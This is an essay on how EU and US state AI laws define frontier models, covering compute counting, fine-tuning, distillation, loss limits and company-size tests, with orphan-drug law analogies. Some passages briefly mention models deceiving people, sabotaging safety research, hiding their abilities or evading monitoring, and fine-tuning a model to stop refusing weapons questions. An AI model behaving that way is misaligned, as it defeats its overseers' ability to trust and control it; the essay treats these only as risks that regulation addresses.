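| Learned from the same broad text, but its developer sells it only for fixing software bugs, 10^24 | Yes, because the Commission counts code as text | Yes, if it can still do many other things |

The requirement to generate language, images or video lets a developer rule out most chess and weather models without testing them. Compute alone would be a poor test of breadth. The transcription model used ten times the threshold amount of compute, but its developer has no reason to document it as if it could draft contracts or write software.

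These answers are easy because the Commission assumes that each model can do only one kind of thing. A transcription model built on a language model might also translate and summarise speech, and a game-playing system that takes spoken instructions might hold a conversation. The guidelines set no minimum number of tasks, and someone could describe writing, testing and explaining code as three tasks or as one. In doubtful cases, the EU therefore relies on a judgement about the model's range of tasks as well as a numerical threshold. A developer can choose how finely to divide those tasks, much as a drug company can choose how finely to divide a disease.

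### Declared purpose and capacity

A developer cannot leave the European category just by declaring a narrow purpose, because the definition depends on what the model can do. The bug-fixing model has the same status whether its developer advertises it to programmers or to everyone. To leave the category, the developer would have to build a model that can do little besides fix bugs, and that model would rightly fall outside it. The orphan subset rule similarly depends on the drug's properties rather than the company's sales plan.

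Elsewhere the AI Act does rely on declared purpose. Its separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems cover finished products for uses such as recruitment, education and border control. Whether a system is high-risk often depends on its "intended purpose", the use its provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Mayer Brown explains that under draft guidance from May 2026, the Commission will treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude the high-risk uses.

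That lets the provider of a general chatbot stay out easily, by writing in the instructions that customers must not use it to rank job applicants. Some customers may do so anyway. The Act can pass the provider's duties on to a customer, but officials would first have to find out what the customer was doing. Drug labels have the same weakness, as modafinil's off-label sales showed.

Declared purpose is still a reasonable test for finished products. A company that sells software for sorting job applications knows what the software is for, and the harm comes from that use. A test based on capability would make nearly all chatbots high-risk, because almost any chatbot could rank job applicants. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not know what thousands of customers will build with it, so the developer cannot declare a single purpose.

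The American state laws combine the two approaches. They define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, is adaptable, and is "designed for generality of output". The word "designed" makes the developer's intentions relevant. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on text from across the internet, but its planning documents mention only a programming assistant. The model meets the first two conditions, but the company could argue that it never designed the model for generality. A judge might well answer that choosing such broad data was a design decision. But the company classifies itself, so the argument might never reach a judge. Replacing "designed for" with "capable of" would remove this argument without burdening the makers of truly narrow models.

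The European Commission has also addressed some other labels that developers might misuse. It treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for work essential to a product it provides to others. A company therefore cannot claim the research and development exclusion by calling such a model a prototype. Similarly, a model does not qualify for the open-source exemptions if its licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence, even if the developer advertises the model as open.

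A developer that supplies its model only outside the EU can avoid a provider's duties by clearly excluding any use of the model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This declaration is safer to allow than a promise about how customers will behave, because the duties pass to the second company instead of disappearing.

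### When two drugs are the same drug

A developer that cannot disguise a model's breadth might still make a new model from an old one and restart the count from zero. Drug companies have long had a similar temptation. If any change to an old medicine made it count as a new drug, a company could switch to a different salt of the same molecule and claim another seven years of orphan exclusivity.

FDA regulations prevent this with a definition of "same drug". For an ordinary small-molecule medicine, officials compare the two products in three steps:

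1. **Compare the active moiety.** This is the part of the molecule responsible for the drug's effect. A different salt or ester of the same moiety does not make a different drug.
2. **Compare the use.** The definition applies when both products are for the same use.
3. **Ask whether the newer product is clinically superior.** It must be more effective, be safer for a substantial portion of patients or, in unusual cases, make some other major contribution to their care. If it is superior, it counts as a different drug.

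The company has to prove that its drug is superior, so it can earn a separate reward for a real improvement but not for a trivial variant. For large molecules such as antibodies, officials compare the main structural features instead of the active moiety and ignore small differences.

The rule failed in court in *Depomed v. HHS* (2014). Depomed sold Gralise, a once-a-day version of gabapentin, for nerve pain after shingles. The FDA had already approved Neurontin, another brand of gabapentin, for that pain. It gave Gralise an orphan designation because the new version could plausibly be superior, then refused exclusivity at approval because Depomed had not shown that it was. The judge ruled for Depomed because the statute granted exclusivity to a drug that had been designated and approved, without requiring proof of superiority at approval. Congress added that requirement in 2017.

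The FDA's rule matched the purpose of the law, but it was in the agency's regulations, and the statute's plain words supported the opposite reading. The agency later lost the Catalyst case for much the same reason. A rule that decides when a changed product counts as new is safer in the statute itself.

### Adding more training to a model

A further round of training is the AI equivalent of a new salt of an existing drug. The American state laws count all of a model's training together. If a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then spends 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. Without the cumulative rule, the developer could call each stage a separate model, and both would be below the 10^26 threshold.

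The rule is less clear when a different company does the second stage. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads SB 53 as probably including the base model's compute. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. Curl warns that if Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. At the prices used above, fine-tuning with 10^21 operations costs about $830, so on this reading a large company could become a frontier developer for that sum if the base model had used more than 10^26 operations.

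Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power. Read literally, this excludes Airbnb, which would have used only 10^21 operations itself, but it could also leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. If one company trains the base with 8 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25, training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 in total, but neither company has used more than 10^26. Nobody would then have to publish a report on the model.

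Curl points out that ignoring the base model's compute would let companies such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool, offer models near the frontier with little oversight. As a compromise, Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to firms with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. California's legislature would have to pass the change, and "substantial" would be another vague term that companies could dispute.

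The EU treats changes to a model differently depending on whether its developer or another company makes them. The European Commission counts everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model. This includes compressing the model or merging its weights with those of other models. Another company that modifies the model becomes its provider only if the change is significant, which as a rough guide means that it takes more than one-third of the compute that went into the original.

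One-third of 8 × 10^25 operations is 2.7 × 10^25, so an outside company that added 3 × 10^25 would become the provider of the new model. Since the base model is above 10^25, the company would also take on the duties for systemic-risk models. Airbnb's 10^21 operations would be far below the one-third threshold.

| Who adds 3 × 10^25 operations to a base of 8 × 10^25? | American state laws | EU |
|---|---|---|
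| The developer of the base | The result is a frontier model, and the developer has duties | It is still the same model, which was already above the systemic-risk line |
| An unrelated company | The result is arguably a frontier model, but perhaps nobody counts as its frontier developer | The second company becomes a provider with duties of its own |

The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed compute threshold instead. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the European threshold would be higher, at 6.7 × 10^25.

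If a company does not know how much compute went into its base model and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model this is 3.3 × 10^24, about an eighth of the true figure in the example above. A company that would otherwise cross this lower line therefore has a good reason to ask the original developer for the actual compute figure.

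The one-third rule also has weaknesses. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Training a model to stop refusing questions about weapons would take far less compute. The Commission's underlying standard, a significant change in capabilities or risk, could cover a company that did this, but only if officials looked beyond the fraction. Several companies could also stay below the threshold by dividing a modification among themselves. If one added 2 × 10^25 operations to the 8 × 10^25 used for the base model, and another then added 2 × 10^25 more, each would add no more than a quarter of the compute already used. Neither would reach the threshold, although their combined additions would equal half the original compute.

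The one-third rule also has the same legal weakness as the FDA's old same-drug rule. It appears only in non-binding guidelines, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

### Training a small model from a large one

Distillation avoids the cumulative rules because the smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of its larger "teacher" and does not contain the teacher's weights. If a teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and its student took 5 × 10^24, the student would fall far below the American threshold, even if it could do nearly everything the teacher can. Counting the teacher's compute too would bring the total to 2.05 × 10^26 and make the student a frontier model.

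A developer that distils its own teacher model still has company-wide duties under the state laws, because training the teacher made it a frontier developer. But it could avoid publishing a transparency report on either model by keeping the teacher in-house and selling only the student.

New York originally covered distilled models but did not count later modifications, while California did the reverse (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). When New York adopted California's definition in March 2026, it began counting later modifications but stopped covering distilled models.

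The lost clause had gaps that its supporters may not have noticed. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a student counted as a frontier model if its own training cost more than $5 million and its teacher met the main test of over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs. At $3 per chip-hour, the student in the example costs about $4.2 million, so the clause would not have covered it. At $4 per chip-hour, it would have cost $5.6 million and been covered.

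Three other details offered ways out:

- **The training method.** The act defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique", in which the student learns from examples. A developer could argue that the clause did not cover reinforcement learning in which the teacher only graded the student's answers.
- **The student's size.** The student had to be smaller than the teacher, so a student of equal size fell outside the definition.
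- **A second generation.** The teacher had to qualify through its own compute. A developer could distil a student from another student, and the clause would not reach it.

The EU counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data for a student model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. For example, a hypothetical teacher with 500 billion parameters that generates 2 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10^24 operations, at two operations per parameter for each token. This raises the student's total from 5 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold of 10^25. If the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps only the best 2 trillion, the discarded text also counts, and the total rises to 1.5 × 10^25, above the threshold.

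The developer could bring the total back down to 5 × 10^24 by publishing the data, because the Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic text. This exclusion is sensible because other developers may be unable to tell such text from the rest of the internet. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, which makes it an unattractive way to game the count.

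### Whether to count the teacher

Curl thinks California may need to count the teacher model's compute, because otherwise developers could avoid SB 53 by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one with frontier capabilities. There are three main objections.

A company that trains its model on the output of another developer's model often cannot find out how much compute that developer used. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the figure for Qwen. A company may also train on another model's output without knowing it, because the internet contains a great deal of text written by AI models. If a law counted every trace of a large model, it would attribute that model's compute to almost any new language model.

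Thousands of people can download an open-weight model and use it to train a small one. A student model trained for a few hundred dollars to sort emails would count as a frontier model if its teacher had used 2 × 10^26 operations. The law would then cover huge numbers of harmless models, which would be a far worse error than missing an occasional student.

If ten students share one teacher, the law would add the teacher's 2 × 10^26 operations to each student's total. The ten totals would add up to 2.05 × 10^27, although the developers had performed only 2.5 × 10^26 operations. This double counting would distort statistics on computing, but it matters less for classification, because officials look at one model at a time and a teacher can pass its abilities to all ten students.

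The tracing objection is strong against a rule that covers everyone, but much weaker when the same company trained both models, because that company has the records for both. A law could count the teacher's compute only when the student's developer, or an affiliate, had trained the teacher. New York's original clause came close to this. It placed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, and many of those would have been distilling their own models. The narrower rule would close the route that worries Curl without covering the email sorter. It would miss a company that distils a rival's model, which is a real gap, but such a company often could not supply the teacher's compute figure anyway.

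Even a rule limited to a company's own teacher models would cover too much, since large developers also make small, weak students for phones. The same-drug rule suggests letting a student inherit its teacher's status unless the developer shows that the student is much less capable. The developer, which has the test results, would bear the burden of proof, as a drug company does when it claims that its new version is superior. Proving that a model lacks an ability is harder than identifying a drug's active moiety, so the exception would depend on the quality of the tests.

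Double counting is a more serious problem when a developer merges models by averaging their weights. Merging takes almost no compute, so the European Commission counts the training of all the models that went into the result. But models that can be merged often share a base, and the guidelines do not specify whether the base counts once or several times. Suppose a developer trains a base with 4 × 10^24 operations, makes three versions with 10^24 more each, and merges them. The total is 7 × 10^24 if the base counts once, which is below the European line, and 1.5 × 10^25 if it counts three times, which is above it. The developer performed only 7 × 10^24 operations, so a clear rule would count each training run once within a single model.

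## Defining by capability or by company size

Rules for counting a teacher model's compute or a merged model's base are complicated because training compute is only a stand-in for what worries legislatures. A law could avoid much of this counting by testing what a model can do, or by regulating large AI companies whatever models they make.

### Naming the danger

California's SB 53 uses compute as a proxy for danger. A capability-based law would define covered models by a dangerous ability, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Whether a model is covered would depend on that ability, not on how much compute its training used. The definition would therefore not become outdated as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

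Some AI companies already define categories by capability in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for it, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

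Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the novices succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it, a gain of 25 percentage points. If the capability category starts at 20 points, a trial with 50 people in each group can't settle whether the model belongs in it, because the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 41 points. Narrowing that range to 5 points either side of the estimate would take about 490 people in each group. Two careful trials of the same model could therefore put it on opposite sides of the line. Training compute is easier to agree on, because two engineers with the same records should get the same figure.

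The developer gets test results only after building the model, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, so a duty that applies before training cannot depend on them. Tests can also understate what a model can do, so a low score is weak evidence that the model belongs outside the category.

### Comparing a model with the best

The EU's standard of "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced models and does not specify any particular danger. This suits a law aimed at the frontier, because nobody has to amend a numerical threshold as models improve.

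Applying it requires some way to rank models. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed to compare models that have taken different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, describes how it combines many benchmarks into one score through item response theory, a statistical method for estimating ability and test difficulty together. The basic relationship is

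expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the values are chosen to best fit all the known results together, a model's capability can be estimated without results from every benchmark.

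The index works less well when every test is easy for the best models. If a is 1, a model 5 units above a benchmark's difficulty should score 99.3%, and one 7 units above it 99.9%, so a large gap in capability barely shows in the results. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) warned early in the year that models were close to exhausting one of the main test suites. The choice of tests also affects the scores. Anthropic's version of the index includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. A regulator would have to require the same tests for everyone and keep adding harder ones.

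A relative standard can also exclude a model that is still dangerous. Suppose the best model scores 160 and officials cover every model within 10 points of it. If the best model a year later scores 180, a new model that scores 165 will fall outside the category, even though it is more capable than any model covered the year before.

The EU limits this problem with its compute presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation explains. The European Commission can also designate a model using criteria in an annex to the Act. Bommasani and colleagues list several, including data set size, energy use, benchmark results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. With so many criteria, the Commission can include an unusual model that could be missed using any single measure,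 but developers will find its decisions hard to predict.

### A definition that a federal body keeps current

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to assign the definition of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models. CAISI would consult the private sector, base the definition on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address, and update it regularly. Unlike under the European standard, a model could stay in the category after better ones appeared if it still had a dangerous ability.

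In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also favours a dynamic definition. Sexton thinks the federal government should have the power to set it, since it can apply one standard across state borders. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would instead adopt a definition matching California's.

Both proposals cite forecasts that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, which would make a category meant for a few exceptional systems much too wide. This is the weaker argument for change, now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation also argues that efficient training will let capable models escape the category, which fits the recent evidence better.

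CAISI could respond faster than a legislature, but a definition that officials can rewrite makes planning harder for developers. It would also let companies argue over what counts as a dangerous capability each time CAISI consulted them. Congress could reduce both problems by listing the dangerous capabilities in the statute and setting the minimum evidence required, as it did for breakthrough therapies. CAISI would then update only the tests. Putting CAISI's authority in the statute would also help in court, since the FDA lost the Depomed and Catalyst cases because its sensible reading conflicted with the statute's plain words.

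### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss falls somewhere between a compute count and a capability test. It measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text before reinforcement learning begins, and a lower loss is better. The loss is the average over all tokens of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

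In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a plan to slow AI development. As Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The commitment would be voluntary, but a law could use the same measurements.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who prefers loss for this reason. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year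 after that. At the old rate, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level, but at the new rate they would reach it in about four months.

Kaplan gives three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning. The table gives OpenAI's loss figures alongside scores on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, as reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

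| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Similarly, a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial can fail to predict the benefit it is supposed to predict.

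The second drawback Kaplan names is that a developer could game the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, explains that a developer could change its training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The cost of the change, c in the decision rule, would be close to zero, so gaming would be worthwhile even if the limit were only slightly inconvenient. Cutting compute, by contrast, usually weakens the model.

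The third is that developers held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

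Kaplan works for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to dismiss as a quirk of scoring. The objections apply mainly to using loss alone, and Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants to add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A single limit for all companies would also require shared test data, because each company now measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

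### When a company writes its own category

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets the developer choose the capability categories in it. A dispute over this arrangement began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model the company had placed in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity.

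OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models in that category from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken the law.

OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on its internal experts' judgment and on proxy tests, which measure something related. On that basis, it believed the model lacked long-range autonomy.

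| Reading of the framework | What puts a model in the category | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's | High cyber risk | Yes |
| OpenAI's | High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | No, if the proxy tests were right |

The model's status depended on which meaning one accepted, so the case meets the test for exploiting a vague word. That doesn't prove that OpenAI acted in bad faith, since a company might sensibly decide that a model good at hacking but unable to work alone for long needs fewer safeguards against going out of control. But the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents.

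A drug company and the FDA may also disagree about what a category means, but the company does not do all three of writing the category, interpreting it and choosing the test. California's attorney general could still enforce the law against OpenAI, though the office would not say whether it is investigating.

A legislature could require that ambiguous wording in a framework count against the developer, just as courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. This would encourage clearer promises but could also encourage smaller ones, because developers can choose what to promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, finds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped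 their own safety promises in the past two years. A definition written by the state would take more work to draft, but developers could not relax it when they wanted to release a model.

### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. This makes most sense for duties that concern the company as a whole, such as protecting its models from theft, supervising the models its staff use internally and letting employees report dangers. It would also remove several ways of gaming a model-based law. A company would gain nothing by training a large model and selling only a distilled version, or by dividing training among several models, because its duties would not depend on which model crossed a threshold.

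California uses company size to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties. The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue and covers "the preceding calendar year" (DLA Piper, 2025). An early version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly analysis, and the legislature raised it to address opponents' concerns.

Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company has time to prepare, but a fast-growing one can stay in the lighter category for a while. A developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The test also counts all revenue, not just revenue from AI. If Airbnb became a frontier developer by fine-tuning someone else's model, as Curl fears it might, its income from holiday rentals could make it a large one.

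In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test for federal law: models above 10^25 operations, plus either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. The spending test would cover companies that train powerful models before they have much to sell. Counting only AI revenue would exempt a hotel chain or a bank that was only trying out AI, but it would also let companies dispute which revenue counts. If a search engine uses AI to choose its advertisements, for example, someone has to decide how much of the advertising revenue comes from AI.

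Bommasani and colleagues compare company size with the other things a threshold could measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees or revenue | Usually before training | Misses small companies with influential models, and can include large ones only exploring AI |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly, and needs frequent updating |
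| The model itself | Results on tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Nobody has settled which tests are trustworthy enough |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer may not know, especially if anyone can download the model |

They advise matching the measure to the purpose of the law. By that standard, revenue is a good guide to which companies can afford an expensive safety programme but a poor guide to whose models are dangerous. They also warn against customary measures of company size that ignore how the AI industry works. Anthropic's spending test partly addresses this objection because it counts only AI research, but a billion-dollar threshold would still miss a developer that achieved a lot with less money.

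### Three difficult companies

The companies in this table are invented, and each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Company | Under California's law | Under Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory with $20 million in revenue that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research | A frontier developer, but not a large one | Covered because of its spending |
| A laboratory with no revenue and a $400 million research budget, which a parent with $10 billion in revenue has spun off but still controls | A large frontier developer | Unclear, because the criteria do not mention affiliates |
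| The same laboratory after the parent gives up control | A frontier developer, but not a large one | Not covered |
| A developer with $100 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget, which lets anyone download its model | A frontier developer, but not a large one | Not covered |

The EU would presume that all three companies' models pose systemic risk if the companies put them on the European market, because the presumption does not depend on company size.

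**The laboratory with little revenue.** Investors can finance a very large training run years before a product pays for it. Under California's law, this laboratory would have the same lighter duties as a small start-up. It would not need a safety framework or face the civil penalty. Small firms are usually spared because they can't afford to comply, but that reason hardly applies to a laboratory with $1.5 billion a year to spend.

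California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. Moving an AI laboratory into a separate company therefore achieves nothing if the parent keeps control. Gaming the definition is expensive because the parent would have to give up control of what may be its most valuable business. Disputes are more likely over what counts as control, for example when two companies each own half of a laboratory, or when the former parent is still its largest investor.

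The phrase about revenue in the preceding calendar year could also be ambiguous if the parent gave up control in December. It could refer to the revenue of the laboratory's current affiliates or of the affiliates it had during that year. Anthropic's proposal would need a similar affiliate rule. Without one, an owner could split $1.6 billion of research spending equally between two companies, each below the spending threshold, and record the revenue in a third.

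A developer's revenue is a poor measure of the influence of a model it gives away. Bommasani and colleagues use the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential and potentially risky model. Counting users wouldn't solve the problem, because people who download a model don't have to tell the developer what they do with it. A size-based law also covers only the original developer, which might shrink or close while thousands of copies of its model remain in use.

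A capability test works better here than company size. Once the model is public, any qualified group can test it without the developer's permission, and the result is relevant to every copy. But a test done after release comes too late to prevent it, and nobody can recall the copies. For models like these, the law would still need a compute threshold or some other early signal so testing could start before release.

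### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Each measure misses something, so legislatures often combine them, as California does with compute and revenue for its heaviest duties. Requiring all the conditions keeps the category small, but it also lets a company avoid the category by failing any one of them, as Nvidia did with its A800 chip.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the duties would cost a company $20 million. It could get below the compute line by accepting a weaker model, which would cost it $40 million in sales, or below the revenue line by restructuring, which would cost $15 million. If the law joins the tests with "and", the company needs only the cheaper change, and gaming pays because $15 million is less than $20 million. If the law joins them with "or", the company has to make both changes at a cost of $55 million, and gaming no longer pays. If neither change affects the cost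 of the other, the general rule is

- for "and", c = the smaller of c₁ and c₂
- for "or", c = c₁ + c₂

The choice also affects how often models are misclassified when no firm is gaming the tests. Suppose each test alone misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and the two tests' errors are independent.

| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
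| One test alone | 20% | 10% |
| Two tests joined by "and" | 36% | 1% |
| Two tests joined by "or" | 4% | 19% |

The real differences would be in the same direction but smaller, because companies with high revenue can also afford large training runs, so the two tests tend to be wrong in the same cases. "Or" suits a light duty such as filing a notice, where covering a harmless model does little harm. Heavy duties make mistakes expensive for honest companies, which is an argument for "and", but they also give companies the strongest reason to escape the rule by avoiding whichever test is easier to avoid.

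Anthropic's proposal covers a developer that meets the compute test and either the revenue or the spending test. A leading company could hardly reduce its AI revenue and its research budget enough to escape, so it would have to keep every model it develops below 10^25 operations. That would be a serious sacrifice today, but a smaller one each year as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic expects this problem and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Adding that threshold with "and" would give developers another way to escape coverage, while adding it with "or" would catch a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold.

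The EU's approach is closer to "or", because a model can enter the systemic-risk category through the compute presumption or through a decision by the Commission. The developer of a harmless model can then ask for it to be removed from the category, but must supply the evidence. This handles mistakes case by case, without giving developers an automatic exit.

California could improve its revenue test without changing the compute line. It could define large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The laboratory with $20 million in revenue would then have to publish a safety framework and would face penalties. A start-up that had trained a frontier model but had only $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would keep its lighter duties.

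## How a claim can be checked

Thresholds for compute, revenue or research spending are useful only if someone can check a company's figures. Orphan-drug law has a procedure for this, although FDA staff have not always documented that they followed it. New York City's law on hiring software lets employers decide whether it covers the software they use, and nobody can tell how many of them are breaking it.

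### Blank boxes at the FDA

When a company requests orphan status, an FDA reviewer is supposed to compare the company's patient estimate with independent sources. GAO's *Orphan Drugs* (2018) examined the standard forms that reviewers had completed for 148 requests, all from the last three months of 2017.

Brennan (2018) reports in *GAO Raises Questions on FDA’s Orphan Drug Designation Process* that the reviewer recorded no independent check of the patient estimate in 23 of the 148 forms, about 16%. Koblitz (2018) notes in *Orphan Report* that at least 102 forms lacked some information, and 48 left out the drug's US marketing history. KFF Health News' *Government Investigation Finds Flaws In the FDA’s Orphan Drug Program* reports that 26 of the requests succeeded despite missing information in the initial review.

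A reviewer who left the box blank may still have checked the claim. One request concerned a disease that already had 36 related orphan designations, according to Pink Sheet, so the reviewer may have known roughly how many patients there were. Some rare diseases have no population studies to compare with. Reviewers had also only started using the form that October, and the number of requests had grown from 185 in 2008 to 527 in 2017. But someone reading the file later can't tell whether the reviewer knew the answer or trusted the company.

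In February 2019 the FDA changed the form and its guidance, and trained reviewers to use them. For example, reviewers can now tick a box in the section on earlier designations to confirm that they found nothing to report, so a reader can tell that they didn't just skip the check.

### When employers decide for themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, and they must publish the results and notify applicants.

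The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The rules can therefore apply to one employer and not to another with the same software, depending on how their managers use the scores. Outsiders can't see how the scores are used, and the employer decides whether the rules apply.

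In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

These numbers may not reflect mass disobedience, because a missing report has several possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may have had the tool audited and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

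Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fail that test. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. An employer that published a poor result could face a discrimination lawsuit costing more than the city's fines, which are at most $1,500 per violation per day.

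The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so the true compliance rate may differ from the one they found. Even with a larger sample, the researchers could not count violations, because they would not know which employers the law covered.

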